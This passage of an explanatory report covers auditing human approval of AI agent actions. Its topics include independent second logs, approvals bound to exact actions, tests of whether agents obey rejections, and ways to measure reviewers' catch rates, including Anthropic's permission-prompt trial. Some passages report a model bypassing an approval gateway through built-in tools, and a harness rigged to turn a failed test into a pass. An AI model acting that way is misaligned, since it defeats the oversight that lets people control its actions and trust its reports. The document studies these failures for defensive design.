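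A second log, kept outside the harness, worked much better. It recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that ran, and the files that changed. In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, checking the two logs against each other exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The test covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes and assumed that whoever ran the second log was honest. The model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the second log, which supports the assumption in this case.

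The second log's source of information also matters. In another experiment, the researchers rigged a harness to change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The log of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness's record. The log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had recorded how the test program actually ended.

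Such second logs seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found none that fully qualified.

### What an independent record can prove

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes a general argument for a second record-keeper. To make a claim such as "a person approves every external email" checkable, the company must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

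The argument generously assumes that the company may leave actions out of its log but never logs an action that didn't happen. It also assumes that independent record-keepers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the company can't change their records.

The agent's log for March would be identical in two different cases. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with proper approval. In the second, it also sends a third email that nobody approved and leaves it out of the log. For a reader who has only that log, "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a reader who must never give a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the latest hash don't help, because they protect only the two entries that the agent wrote. The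 gateway's log does help, because it lists two emails in the first case and three in the second.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One email without an approval is enough, provided that the log which should contain the approval is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every email. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment in advance through an authorisation server, a system that issues permissions. The example moves through five states of the evidence:

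- The firm's settings include an approval step. The claim remains undecidable, because settings don't show which emails the agent sent.
- For one email, the agent's log, the server and the mail gateway all agree. That email complied with the policy.
- For another, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval. This contradicts the claim.
- For a third, the firm lost the server's log for that hour. The verdict on that email is undecidable, and the lost log is a failure in its own right.
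- The agent's signed log lists three emails and verifies correctly, but the gateway lists four. The fourth is undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

The payments company's bank already keeps an independent record. Suppose the company's log for one week contains 970 approved payments above $1,000, and the bank statement lists 971. The extra payment may have bypassed the gate, someone may have deleted its log entry, or an employee may have made it by hand. If the agent has its own bank login, the company can rule out the last explanation. The investigator should also look for payments in the log that the bank never made.

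The bank has no record of the change to Harlow's account details on 2 March, because it happened entirely inside the company. The supplier database therefore has to keep its own log, which neither the agent nor the team that runs it can alter.

### Approvals that only the company records

A bank statement can confirm that a payment happened, but not that a clerk approved it. Zhao proves that if only the audited party records the approvals, an auditor cannot conclude that a person approved every action without risking a wrong verdict. The proof again compares two possible worlds, in which the company's log and the bank statement are the same. In one, clerk C-07 clicks "approve" and the software writes "approved by C-07". In the other, nobody clicks anything and the software writes the same entry.

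The remedy is to send approvals through a system that the agent's team doesn't control. The clerk could sign in to a separate authorisation server to approve the payee, account number and amount, and the server would record the approval. Zhao cites a current IETF draft on agent identity, which states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Cryptography proves who approved an action only if no one else can use the approver's key. In Kodathala's gateway, every user message carries a code computed with a secret key, and the gateway keeps a copy of that key to check the code. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway could therefore produce a valid code itself. An operator who trusts the gateway can rely on the code, but an outsider who distrusts the operator can't. A public-key signature avoids this problem if the clerk's private key stays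 on a device that the operator can't use.

Zhao's result rules out certainty, a stricter standard than auditors normally use. Auditors often work from samples and accept a small risk of error. The paper does not address sampling, and no one has yet tested its method on real records. If a company's own software is the only source of its approval log, a reader who accepts the log is trusting the company. The company may well be honest, and the clerk's testimony could make that more likely, but the reader is still relying on trust. Even an independently recorded approval can't show what the clerk understood.

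### Tying an approval to one exact action

An entry that reads "approved by C-07" doesn't stop the payment system from sending a different payment. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that logs describe past events and don't authorise the next one. Software has to check the approval before the action runs.

A lecture at the University of Texas, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, sets out a simple way to do this. For a supplier payment, it would work as follows:

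1. The software writes the payee, full account number, amount and other arguments in a fixed format and hashes them. The format has to be fixed because "$4,800.00" and "4800" would give different hashes.
2. The clerk's approval contains that hash, the clerk's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the lecture) and a random number that works only once.
3. Just before paying, the software hashes the call that it is about to run. It stops if the hash differs, the approval has expired or the random number has already served its purpose.
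4. The software rechecks the facts that the approval depended on, for instance that the invoice is still unpaid.
5. After the payment, it stores a receipt that someone can compare with the bank's record.

The hash prevents the agent from getting approval for one account and paying another, and the random number prevents one approval from releasing two payments. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, comes with a mathematical proof of a similar property, that every protected call must use up one permit matching its exact operation and arguments.

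Rechecking the facts detects changes in the outside world. The Harlow request waited 93 minutes in the queue. If another clerk had paid the invoice by hand during that time, the agent's call would still have matched its hash, and without a recheck the company would have paid twice.

These steps would not have prevented the Harlow fraud, because the call the clerk approved already contained the fraudulent account number. The hash would have covered that number even though the clerk's screen never displayed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore also bind the approval to the policy version and to a stored copy of the evidence the reviewer saw. If the reviewer edits the action, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may run.

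All of this fails if the agent has another way to act. An agent that holds the bank password can pay without approval, so in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design only the program that checks the approval holds the credential. In Kodathala's tests with two agent products, when the built-in tools stayed on alongside the gateway, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway.

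Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design by replaying old data. They converted 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions into their format, and wherever the data included the approved content, its hash matched on replay. They did not try the design in a working approval system, so the results show that it is feasible but don't show how many bad actions it would prevent.

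The replay showed the value of recording which rule released an action. One simulated rule let short, apparently low-risk translations skip human review. The records made it possible to trace a jump in disagreements to that rule. Human translators had edited about 63% of the additional translations it let through.

### Testing whether the answer takes effect

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents obey approvals and rejections. They required that a rejected action never happen and that an approved action be completed if it was still possible and its conditions still held. They ran each case twice, once with each answer, because an agent that does nothing would pass the rejection test and one that acts regardless of the answer would pass the approval test. To judge the result, they checked what had changed in the underlying data instead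 of relying on the agent's report.

In a simulated online shop, three models each handled 100 of these pairs. None of the 300 rejected actions happened, but with only 100 rejections per model, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7% for each model. Seven of the 300 approved actions were left unfinished, four by GPT-6.1-Sol, three by Claude Haiku 5.5 and none by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one case, the agent cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the user had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked for fresh confirmation, which many shops would want. The rate was similar in a further 3,300 approvals, where 68 (2.1%) were left unfinished. The researchers chose risky cases, so these rates don't carry over to everyday use.

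Two agent frameworks lost approved work more systematically. With Google's ADK, a user who approved two cancellations in one reply got only one of them, in all three tasks and with all three models. When the user sent the approvals separately, both cancellations went through. When CrewAI resumed some tasks after a pause, it stored the approval but never put the approved step back on its schedule. As a result, 336 of 672 approved actions didn't run, though all 672 rejections held. After the researchers repaired the code, all 672 approved actions ran. These tests repeated 42 shop tasks under different conditions, so they don't imply that CrewAI users lose half of their approvals.

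A lost approval can look like the Harlow fraud from the outside. If the framework had dropped the clerk's approval, Harlow would also have reported an unpaid invoice. The investigator could tell the two cases apart because the record has a separate entry for the executed call.

Deng and colleagues also showed why conditions need rechecking. In a simulated bank, a user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used part of the money before the transfer ran. With Agno, a third framework, the transfer still went ahead in all four of these runs for each of the three models.

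In some public workflows, rejecting an action had no effect. The researchers took 100 workflows for n8n, a tool that connects apps into automated sequences, and could compare the effects of approval and rejection in 59 of them. Rejection stopped the action in 55. Of the other four, one sent a customer a reply, another queued a video for production and a third published a social media post, all without checking which answer the person had given. The fourth followed its path for rejections, but that path set the status to "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so a check that only looked for one would have passed them. They make up 6.8% of the 59, but this figure doesn't estimate how common the fault is, because the researchers had picked workflows with approval steps they could interpret.

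### Matching answers to payments

An investigator can look for the same faults by matching each answer in the log to the bank's records.

| Answer in the log | Payment at the bank | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | One, with the same details | The system obeyed |
| Approved | None | The software lost the approval, the payment failed, or it is still pending |
| Approved | One, with a different account or amount | The call changed after approval |
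| Approved | Two or more | One approval released several payments |
| Rejected | None | The system obeyed |
| Rejected | One | The system ignored the rejection, or someone paid another way |
| No answer | One | The payment bypassed the gate, a standing rule allowed it, or an entry is missing |

Each payment sent to the bank should include its request number, because two $4,800 payments to the same supplier are otherwise hard to tell apart. The company also has to decide how long an approved payment may stay pending, since one approved on a Friday evening may not reach the bank until Monday. There are only about 30 rejections a week, so the company can check every one. Before launch and after each update to the agent's software, it can also approve one dummy payment, reject another and confirm that only the approved one reaches a test account.

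## How is a reviewer's catch rate measured?

Comparing the log with the bank statement shows whether the company's software followed the clerks' decisions, but not whether those decisions were right. To measure that, the company needs the clerks' catch rate, which is the share of bad requests that they stop. But nobody knows how many of the 970 requests they approve each week are bad, meaning that the clerks should have stopped them.

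### Why the approval rate is no help

Teams with the same 97% approval rate can differ widely in how many bad requests they catch. In the table, the careful clerks catch all of them, while the careless clerks reject 3% of requests at random.

| | Careful clerks, reliable agent | Careless clerks, unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad requests among them | 30 | 200 |
| Catches | 30 | 6 |
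| False alarms | 0 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

If b is the share of requests that are bad, then:

Rejection rate = b × catch rate + (1 − b) × false alarm rate

The log gives the left side. All three quantities on the right are unknown, so no amount of log data will settle them.

Comparing the rejection rates of clerks who draw from the same queue helps a little, because b is then roughly the same for each clerk. Evidence on this comes from cervical screening, where laboratory staff examine cell samples under a microscope and pass on any that look abnormal. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) compared how often each screener called a sample abnormal with the share of abnormal samples that the screener caught. The correlation was 0.83 in a period when the laboratory as a whole caught 85% of abnormal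 samples, but only 0.28 in the next period, when it caught 88%. Some of that drop may be chance, because there were only 11 screeners in one period and 15 in the other. An unusually low rejection rate is a reason to check a clerk's work more closely, but it can't replace that check.

### Re-reviewing a sample of approvals

The most direct method is to check the clerks' answers again. Suppose a senior colleague goes through the week's 30 rejections and a random sample of 200 approvals, with all the documents and no queue waiting. The colleague agrees with 24 of the rejections and finds 4 approvals that the clerks should have rejected. The rest is arithmetic:

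- Misses: 4 ÷ 200 × 970 ≈ 19.4
- Catch rate: 24 ÷ (24 + 19.4) ≈ 55%
- False alarm rate: 6 ÷ (6 + 950.6) ≈ 0.6%

*Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes the same calculation at a Manchester hospital, where staff retested a sample of people with negative results three months later and scaled up the number of positives. The sample has to be random, because the 4 finds can't be scaled up to 970 if the colleague picks approvals that look suspicious. A company that cares most about large payments can sample them more heavily, as long as it scales up large and small payments separately.

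The estimate of 55% depends on only four finds, and another random sample might easily have contained two or seven. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated in such a way that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For a share p found in a sample of n, Wilson's formula works well even when the numbers are small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

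For 4 out of 200, this gives 0.8% to 5.0%. Among 970 approvals, that is between about 8 and 49 misses, so the catch rate is between 33% and 76%. (The true range is slightly narrower, because 200 is a large part of 970.) A manager can't yet tell from this whether the clerks catch most bad requests. If the company repeats the exercise for four weeks and the proportions stay the same, the range narrows to 43% to 67%.

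The method's main weakness is that the colleague misses things too, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Renshaw and colleagues report that most American laboratories, using re-review, put their own catch rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies found about 80%. Earlier research found that the re-reviewers' own catch rate was 30% when every grade of abnormality counted and zero when only the more serious grades did. People who know that a colleague has already passed a sample probably don't expect to find much in it.

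The company can measure the colleague's own catch rate by mixing known bad requests into the sample. Suppose it hides the original answers and adds 20 rejected requests that someone else has confirmed were bad. If the colleague stops only 10 of these, the colleague's catch rate is about 50%. The 4 bad approvals the colleague found then suggest that there were 8 in the sample and about 39 among the 970, which lowers the estimate of the clerks' catch rate from 55% to 38%. Even that is probably too high, because a clerk caught each of the 20 added requests, so they are likely to be easier to catch than the ones that got through.

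Renshaw and colleagues' laboratory made such a check routine by adding a quick look before each full examination. One screener spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 samples, and then a different screener examined the sample fully without knowing the first result. The full examination showed how many abnormal samples the quick look had missed. That number was used to correct the catch rates, which ranged from 64% to 100% for individual screeners after correction.

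### Planting requests that are known to be bad

If the company puts bad requests into the queue itself, it knows how many there are. The catch rate for these planted requests is the number the reviewer stopped divided by the number planted.

Airports have tested screeners this way for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection at security checkpoints. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The system records each projected item as a hit or a miss.

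*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. Projection scores can therefore show which screeners are better at finding prohibited items, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real ones.

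#### Realism

The gap may exist because many projected images look wrong. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws score well without getting better at finding weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when items were projected onto loose belongings in a tray (65%) than onto bags (8%).

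A planted payment can have unintended flaws, such as a supplier nobody has heard of or an invoice number in the wrong format. It can also be too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. Its creators inserted 100 errors into ten papers, and the first set was too basic to distinguish good systems from better ones. They made some of the harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. A payments version would be a request with no purchase order attached, where everything on the screen is correct and the clerk has to notice what is missing. The company's own misses are probably the best source of planted tests. For example, it could copy the Harlow request and change the supplier and amount.

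The planted request must also really be bad. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) altered 34 of an AI system's scores for teaching videos to see whether experts would notice. It later dropped 8 of them, because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. If the company planted requests like those 8, it would mark clerks down for reasonable answers.

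#### Blinding

Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which requests are tests, but they can know that tests exist. Buser and colleagues' screeners knew the projection system was monitoring them. Dong and colleagues warned their experts that the AI system could be wrong, without mentioning that anyone had altered its scores. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, the paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

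People who expect tests may be more alert than usual, which inflates the result of a one-week exercise. This matters less in a permanent programme, because the clerks are just as alert when a real fraud arrives, and the tests would be hard to keep secret for long anyway. The immediate feedback airports give has a different drawback. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners who rarely meet a threat outside the tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected item.

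#### Frequency

Airports project images of threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. They deliberately make these tests far more common than real bombs, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Frequent tests may therefore improve the clerks' performance as well as measure it, and the measured catch rate wouldn't hold if the tests stopped.

The payments company could plant 20 tests a week among its 1,000 real requests. If the clerks stop 16 of the tests, the measured catch rate is 80%, but Wilson's formula gives a range of 58% to 92% for the true rate. The range narrows to 71% to 87% if they stop 80 out of 100, and to 74% to 85% if they stop 160 out of 200. If they stop all 20 in a week, the range still extends down to 84%.

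Judging individual clerks takes longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. Reliability rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

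Here r₁ is the current reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many tests. At the airport, screeners needed an average of 125 tests each to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. If five clerks at the payments company share 20 tests a week, each gets four, and reaching 214 would take about a year. The airport's figures won't carry over exactly, but a small company can realistically measure little beyond its team's overall catch rate. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also advises pooling the data and using a large, representative library of test items.

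The image library also needs regular updating. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they had begun to recognise the images. With nearly everyone scoring around 90%, the tests no longer distinguished well between screeners, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

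#### Blocking the request

A clerk will approve some of the planted payments, and those must not go out. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose injecting wrong but benign actions and intercepting them. At the payments company, the program that releases payments could keep a list of planted request numbers, hidden from the clerks, and refuse to pay them. The bank account in each planted request should belong to the company, so that if the block fails, the company loses at most a bank fee.

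The log has to mark each planted test, in a place clerks can't see. Without the mark, a later investigator may mistake the test for an attempted fraud, and the tests will distort the approval rate. If the test is an altered copy of a real request, the real request has to return to the queue afterwards, just as the airport screener looks at the bag a second time.

#### What planted tests leave out

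The catch rate covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Planting bad requests also doesn't measure the false alarm rate. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers, checked catches and false alarms separately. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the system would find, and people verified the mistakes it flagged. The company can do the same by planting bad requests and checking whether its clerks' rejections of real requests were correct.

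Planted tests raise the same worry about surveillance as detailed logs do. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", warn that employers can reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people try to score well on it. A clerk whose bonus depends on the results of planted tests has a reason to learn what the tests look like. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is more favourable. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful.

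### Comparing two independent reviewers

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, also works for errors. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Suppose two clerks review the same 700 requests without seeing each other's answers. Clerk A finds 20 bad requests, clerk B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20, so B's catch rate is about 50%. B's 15 finds should then be half of the total:

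Total bad requests ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

A's catch rate is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. Together they found 25 different bad requests, so about 5 got past both. No one had to plant bad requests or know the right answers in advance, but someone has to confirm that the 25 finds are bad. If 5 of A's finds were false alarms that B didn't share, the estimated total would fall from 30 to 15 × 15 ÷ 10 = 22.5.

This is the same calculation used to correct a re-review for the re-reviewer's own misses. B finds about half of the bad requests and found 5 that A missed, so A missed about 10. In both calculations, when the counts are small, a difference of a few finds changes the estimate a lot. If both reviewers had found the same 12 bad requests, the estimated total would be 25, and with 8 it would be 37.5.

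The larger problem is that the estimate is valid only if the clerks miss things independently of each other. Suppose the 700 requests also contained 12 with a fraudulent account number that didn't appear on the screen, as in the Harlow case. Neither clerk could catch these, so their lists and the estimate of 30 would stay the same. But the true total would be 42, so A's true catch rate would be 48% instead of 67%, and B's would be 36%. In milder cases, some requests are harder for everybody, so the clerks' lists overlap more than they would by chance. This makes the estimated total too low and the estimated catch rates too high.

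Anthropic's trial provides a test of capture-recapture because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Each of 1,053 testers saw one. The testers stopped 143, the company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and 137 were on both lists. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 937 × 143 ÷ 137 ≈ 978, which is 7% too low. The error is fairly small, possibly because people and software have different blind spots. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* similarly reports that different AI models were surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they caught. Two clerks with the same training and the same screen probably share more blind spots.

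The opposite error is possible if reviewers specialise. If A mostly checks account numbers and B mostly looks for duplicate invoices, they will find few of the same problems, and the estimated total will be too high.

### Counting later incidents and reversals

The company can use the request number on each payment to trace a later complaint, fraud report or audit finding back to a clerk's approval and count that approval as a miss.

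Suppose reviewers made 24 catches in one week, and three bad approvals from that week have surfaced after a month. The catch rate appears to be 24 ÷ 27, or 89%. After eight months, eight in total have surfaced, and the apparent rate is 24 ÷ 32, or 75%. Re-review of the same week suggested about 19 misses and a catch rate of 55%. The rate based on incidents can only fall as more bad approvals surface, so it is best read as an upper limit. Recent weeks will always look better than older ones, even if the review hasn't changed.

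Some misses are more likely to surface than others. A supplier will complain about not being paid but may not mention being paid twice. Managers also hear about false alarms sooner than misses, because a supplier whose genuine invoice was rejected will call within weeks. Managers who rely only on complaints may therefore conclude that the clerks are too strict when they are too lenient.

Unlike the other methods, incidents can reveal a kind of error that nobody at the company had thought of. Harlow's complaint exposed a fault in the screen that a re-reviewer using the same screen would have missed.

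However, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the reviewer made a mistake. Researchers in England re-examined 3,759 cervical samples that laboratories had classed as normal, from patients who later developed cancer. According to *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease*, 45% still looked normal, 11% were inadequate for a judgement, and 44% showed abnormal cells. Counting every sample as a screener's miss would have more than doubled the number of misses.

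Someone who knows how a case ended may also see warning signs that weren't obvious at the time. To guard against this, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, mixed each such sample with two others. Three experienced pathologists examined the whole set independently, and a verdict needed at least two to agree. The payments company could likewise mix a disputed approval with ordinary ones and ask colleagues who haven't heard about the incident to review them all.

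### Why a high catch rate isn't enough

A reviewer who rejects every request has a catch rate of 100%, so the catch rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell good requests from bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal on a screen, separates that ability from the reviewer's tendency to reject requests.

In signal detection theory, each request leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Bad requests raise more suspicion on average, but some look ordinary, and some acceptable requests look odd. The reviewer rejects requests that raise suspicion above a certain level, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more bad requests but also causes more false alarms, so catching more without adding false alarms requires better discrimination between bad and acceptable requests.

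Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the usual measure of discrimination, called sensitivity or d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The criterion, c, is minus the average of the two z values. A negative c means the reviewer is quick to reject.

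| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Clerk B | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Clerk C, who rejects nearly everything | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.33 |
| The company's clerks, from the re-review | 55% | 0.6% | 2.63 | 1.18 |

For clerk A, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.49 when calculated from unrounded values. Clerk C has the highest catch rate but a d′ of zero, because C's answers don't depend on whether a request is bad. The company's clerks catch only 55% of bad requests, but they have the highest d′ in the table. On this reading, they can recognise bad requests but are too reluctant to reject them, so encouraging them to reject more requests might help more than training.

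That reading could be wrong, because the theory assumes the clerk examines every request. A clerk who examines half of the requests perfectly and approves the rest unread also has a catch rate of about 50% and almost no false alarms. Under the formula, this clerk would appear able but reluctant, when the real problem is that half of the requests go unread. The clerk's d′ also depends on whether the relevant cues are accessible, and in the Harlow case the decisive cue wasn't on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human oversight as a signal detection task, separates whether cues are accessible from whether the person notices them.

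Even in baggage screening, d′ isn't as independent of the criterion as it should be. Sterchi and colleagues asked 31 airport screeners to be readier to reject bags, and their d′ fell, although their ability presumably hadn't changed. An alternative measure stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate))

With s = 1, this is the same as d′. The researchers recommend reporting it with s = 0.5 alongside d′. At 0.5, clerks A and B are almost equal, at 2.10 and 2.08, and the company's clerks drop from first place, with 1.75. But clerk C gets 1.47 instead of zero, which makes no sense. Nobody knows which value of s suits payment approvals, so ranking clerks by either measure would be unwise. Reporting the catch rate and the false alarm rate together is enough to reveal the problem with clerk C.

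*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a catch rate can mislead by itself. Five AI models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, but they also rejected 39% of the good ones, and 60% when the recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully another AI system had checked it. With the account, the models were more suspicious (the response criterion, c, moved from −0.94 to −1.59) but not much better at telling good recommendations from bad (sensitivity, d′, went from 2.42 to 2.66). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that accuracy figures can hide the same thing in people, because two people can be right equally often while demanding very different amounts of evidence.

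Whether a reviewer should be more suspicious depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how many requests are bad. In Chen and colleagues' test, half of the recommendations were bad, and they calculate that the extra rejections would be worthwhile only if a miss did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. At the payments company, where about 4% of requests are bad, the same change would cause about 200 more false alarms a week and less than one more catch, so a miss would have to do over 300 times as much harm as a false alarm.

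### When people disagree about what is bad

All of these figures depend on somebody's judgement that a request was bad. That judgement is clear for a payment to a fraudster's account, but less so for an invoice that is 3% above the purchase order or a genuine payment that is missing a second signature. People who review agents' actions often disagree about which ones are too risky to allow.

Disagreement about which approvals were bad can change the catch rate as much as sampling error does. The senior colleague found 4 bad approvals among 200. A stricter colleague might have found 7, which would imply 34 misses and a catch rate of 41%, while a more lenient one might have found 2, for a catch rate of 71%. These calculations leave the 24 correct rejections unchanged, though a different standard would probably alter that number too. In cervical screening, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance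 and False Negatives* reports that published figures for the share of negative results found to be false on review range from 15% to 65%. Differences in strictness and in the samples may account for some of that spread.

To limit the problem, the company can write down what counts as a bad request before anyone draws the sample, and have two people judge each case separately. When they disagree, it can calculate the catch rate twice, first counting the disputed cases as bad and then as acceptable. Planted tests should use only requests that both people consider bad. If the company later changes its definition, it has to rejudge the old samples before comparing the new catch rate with earlier ones.

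## How often do reviewers catch a dangerous request, and why does the rate fall?

Plainly destructive commands make good planted tests because people rarely disagree about whether they are bad. Anthropic used them in its trial of permission prompts, published in August 2026. The trial gives the most direct evidence so far of how well people review an agent's actions.

### The trial of permission prompts

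A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which they used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested its automated check on the same commands.

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the check blocked 89%. The check stopped 800 commands that the testers did not, and the testers stopped 6 that the check did not. The table gives the full breakdown.

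| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers would have added little as a second line of defence behind the software check. They stopped only 5% of the 116 commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, a rate 0.6 percentage points higher than the check alone. Whatever made a command hard for the software to recognise seems to have made it hard for people too.

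Testers also did worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

### Weaknesses of the trial

Chance adds little uncertainty to the catch rate. With 1,053 testers, Wilson's formula gives a range of 11.6% to 15.8%. But that range applies only to these testers under these conditions, which were unusual.

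The testers weren't working on their own code, and no command could destroy anything they cared about. They were also new to the project, so they may have mistaken an odd command for part of somebody else's set-up. These conditions probably made them less careful than a programmer with a live database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake can look like routine work, as the Harlow payment did. The rate for programmers at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. The figure is an even weaker guide to clerks whose main job is to approve payments.

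Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the result fits two situations. One tester in seven may read every prompt while the others read none, or every tester may read about one prompt in seven. A company could find careful reviewers and give them the riskiest requests only in the first situation. Planting several dangerous commands per tester would have helped to distinguish the two.

For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, or how many testers had answered 50 prompts by then. If the command appeared after a set number of minutes, the testers who had answered the most prompts would mostly be fast clickers, who probably miss more at any stage. If the vendor randomly assigned the command's position in the sequence of prompts, this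 problem largely disappears. The decline is plausible on other grounds, but its size is uncertain.

The published results also don't include a false alarm rate for either the testers or the check, so the gap between 13.6% and 89% doesn't measure judgement alone. Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one.

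### Evidence from everyday use

Anthropic also published data from real sessions, in which users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A user may reject a safe plan because it does too much or takes the wrong approach, while most commands are routine steps that any reviewer would approve.

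In March, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%, so the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% in five months. The cause could be less attentive users, a better agent, or a change in which actions trigger a prompt.

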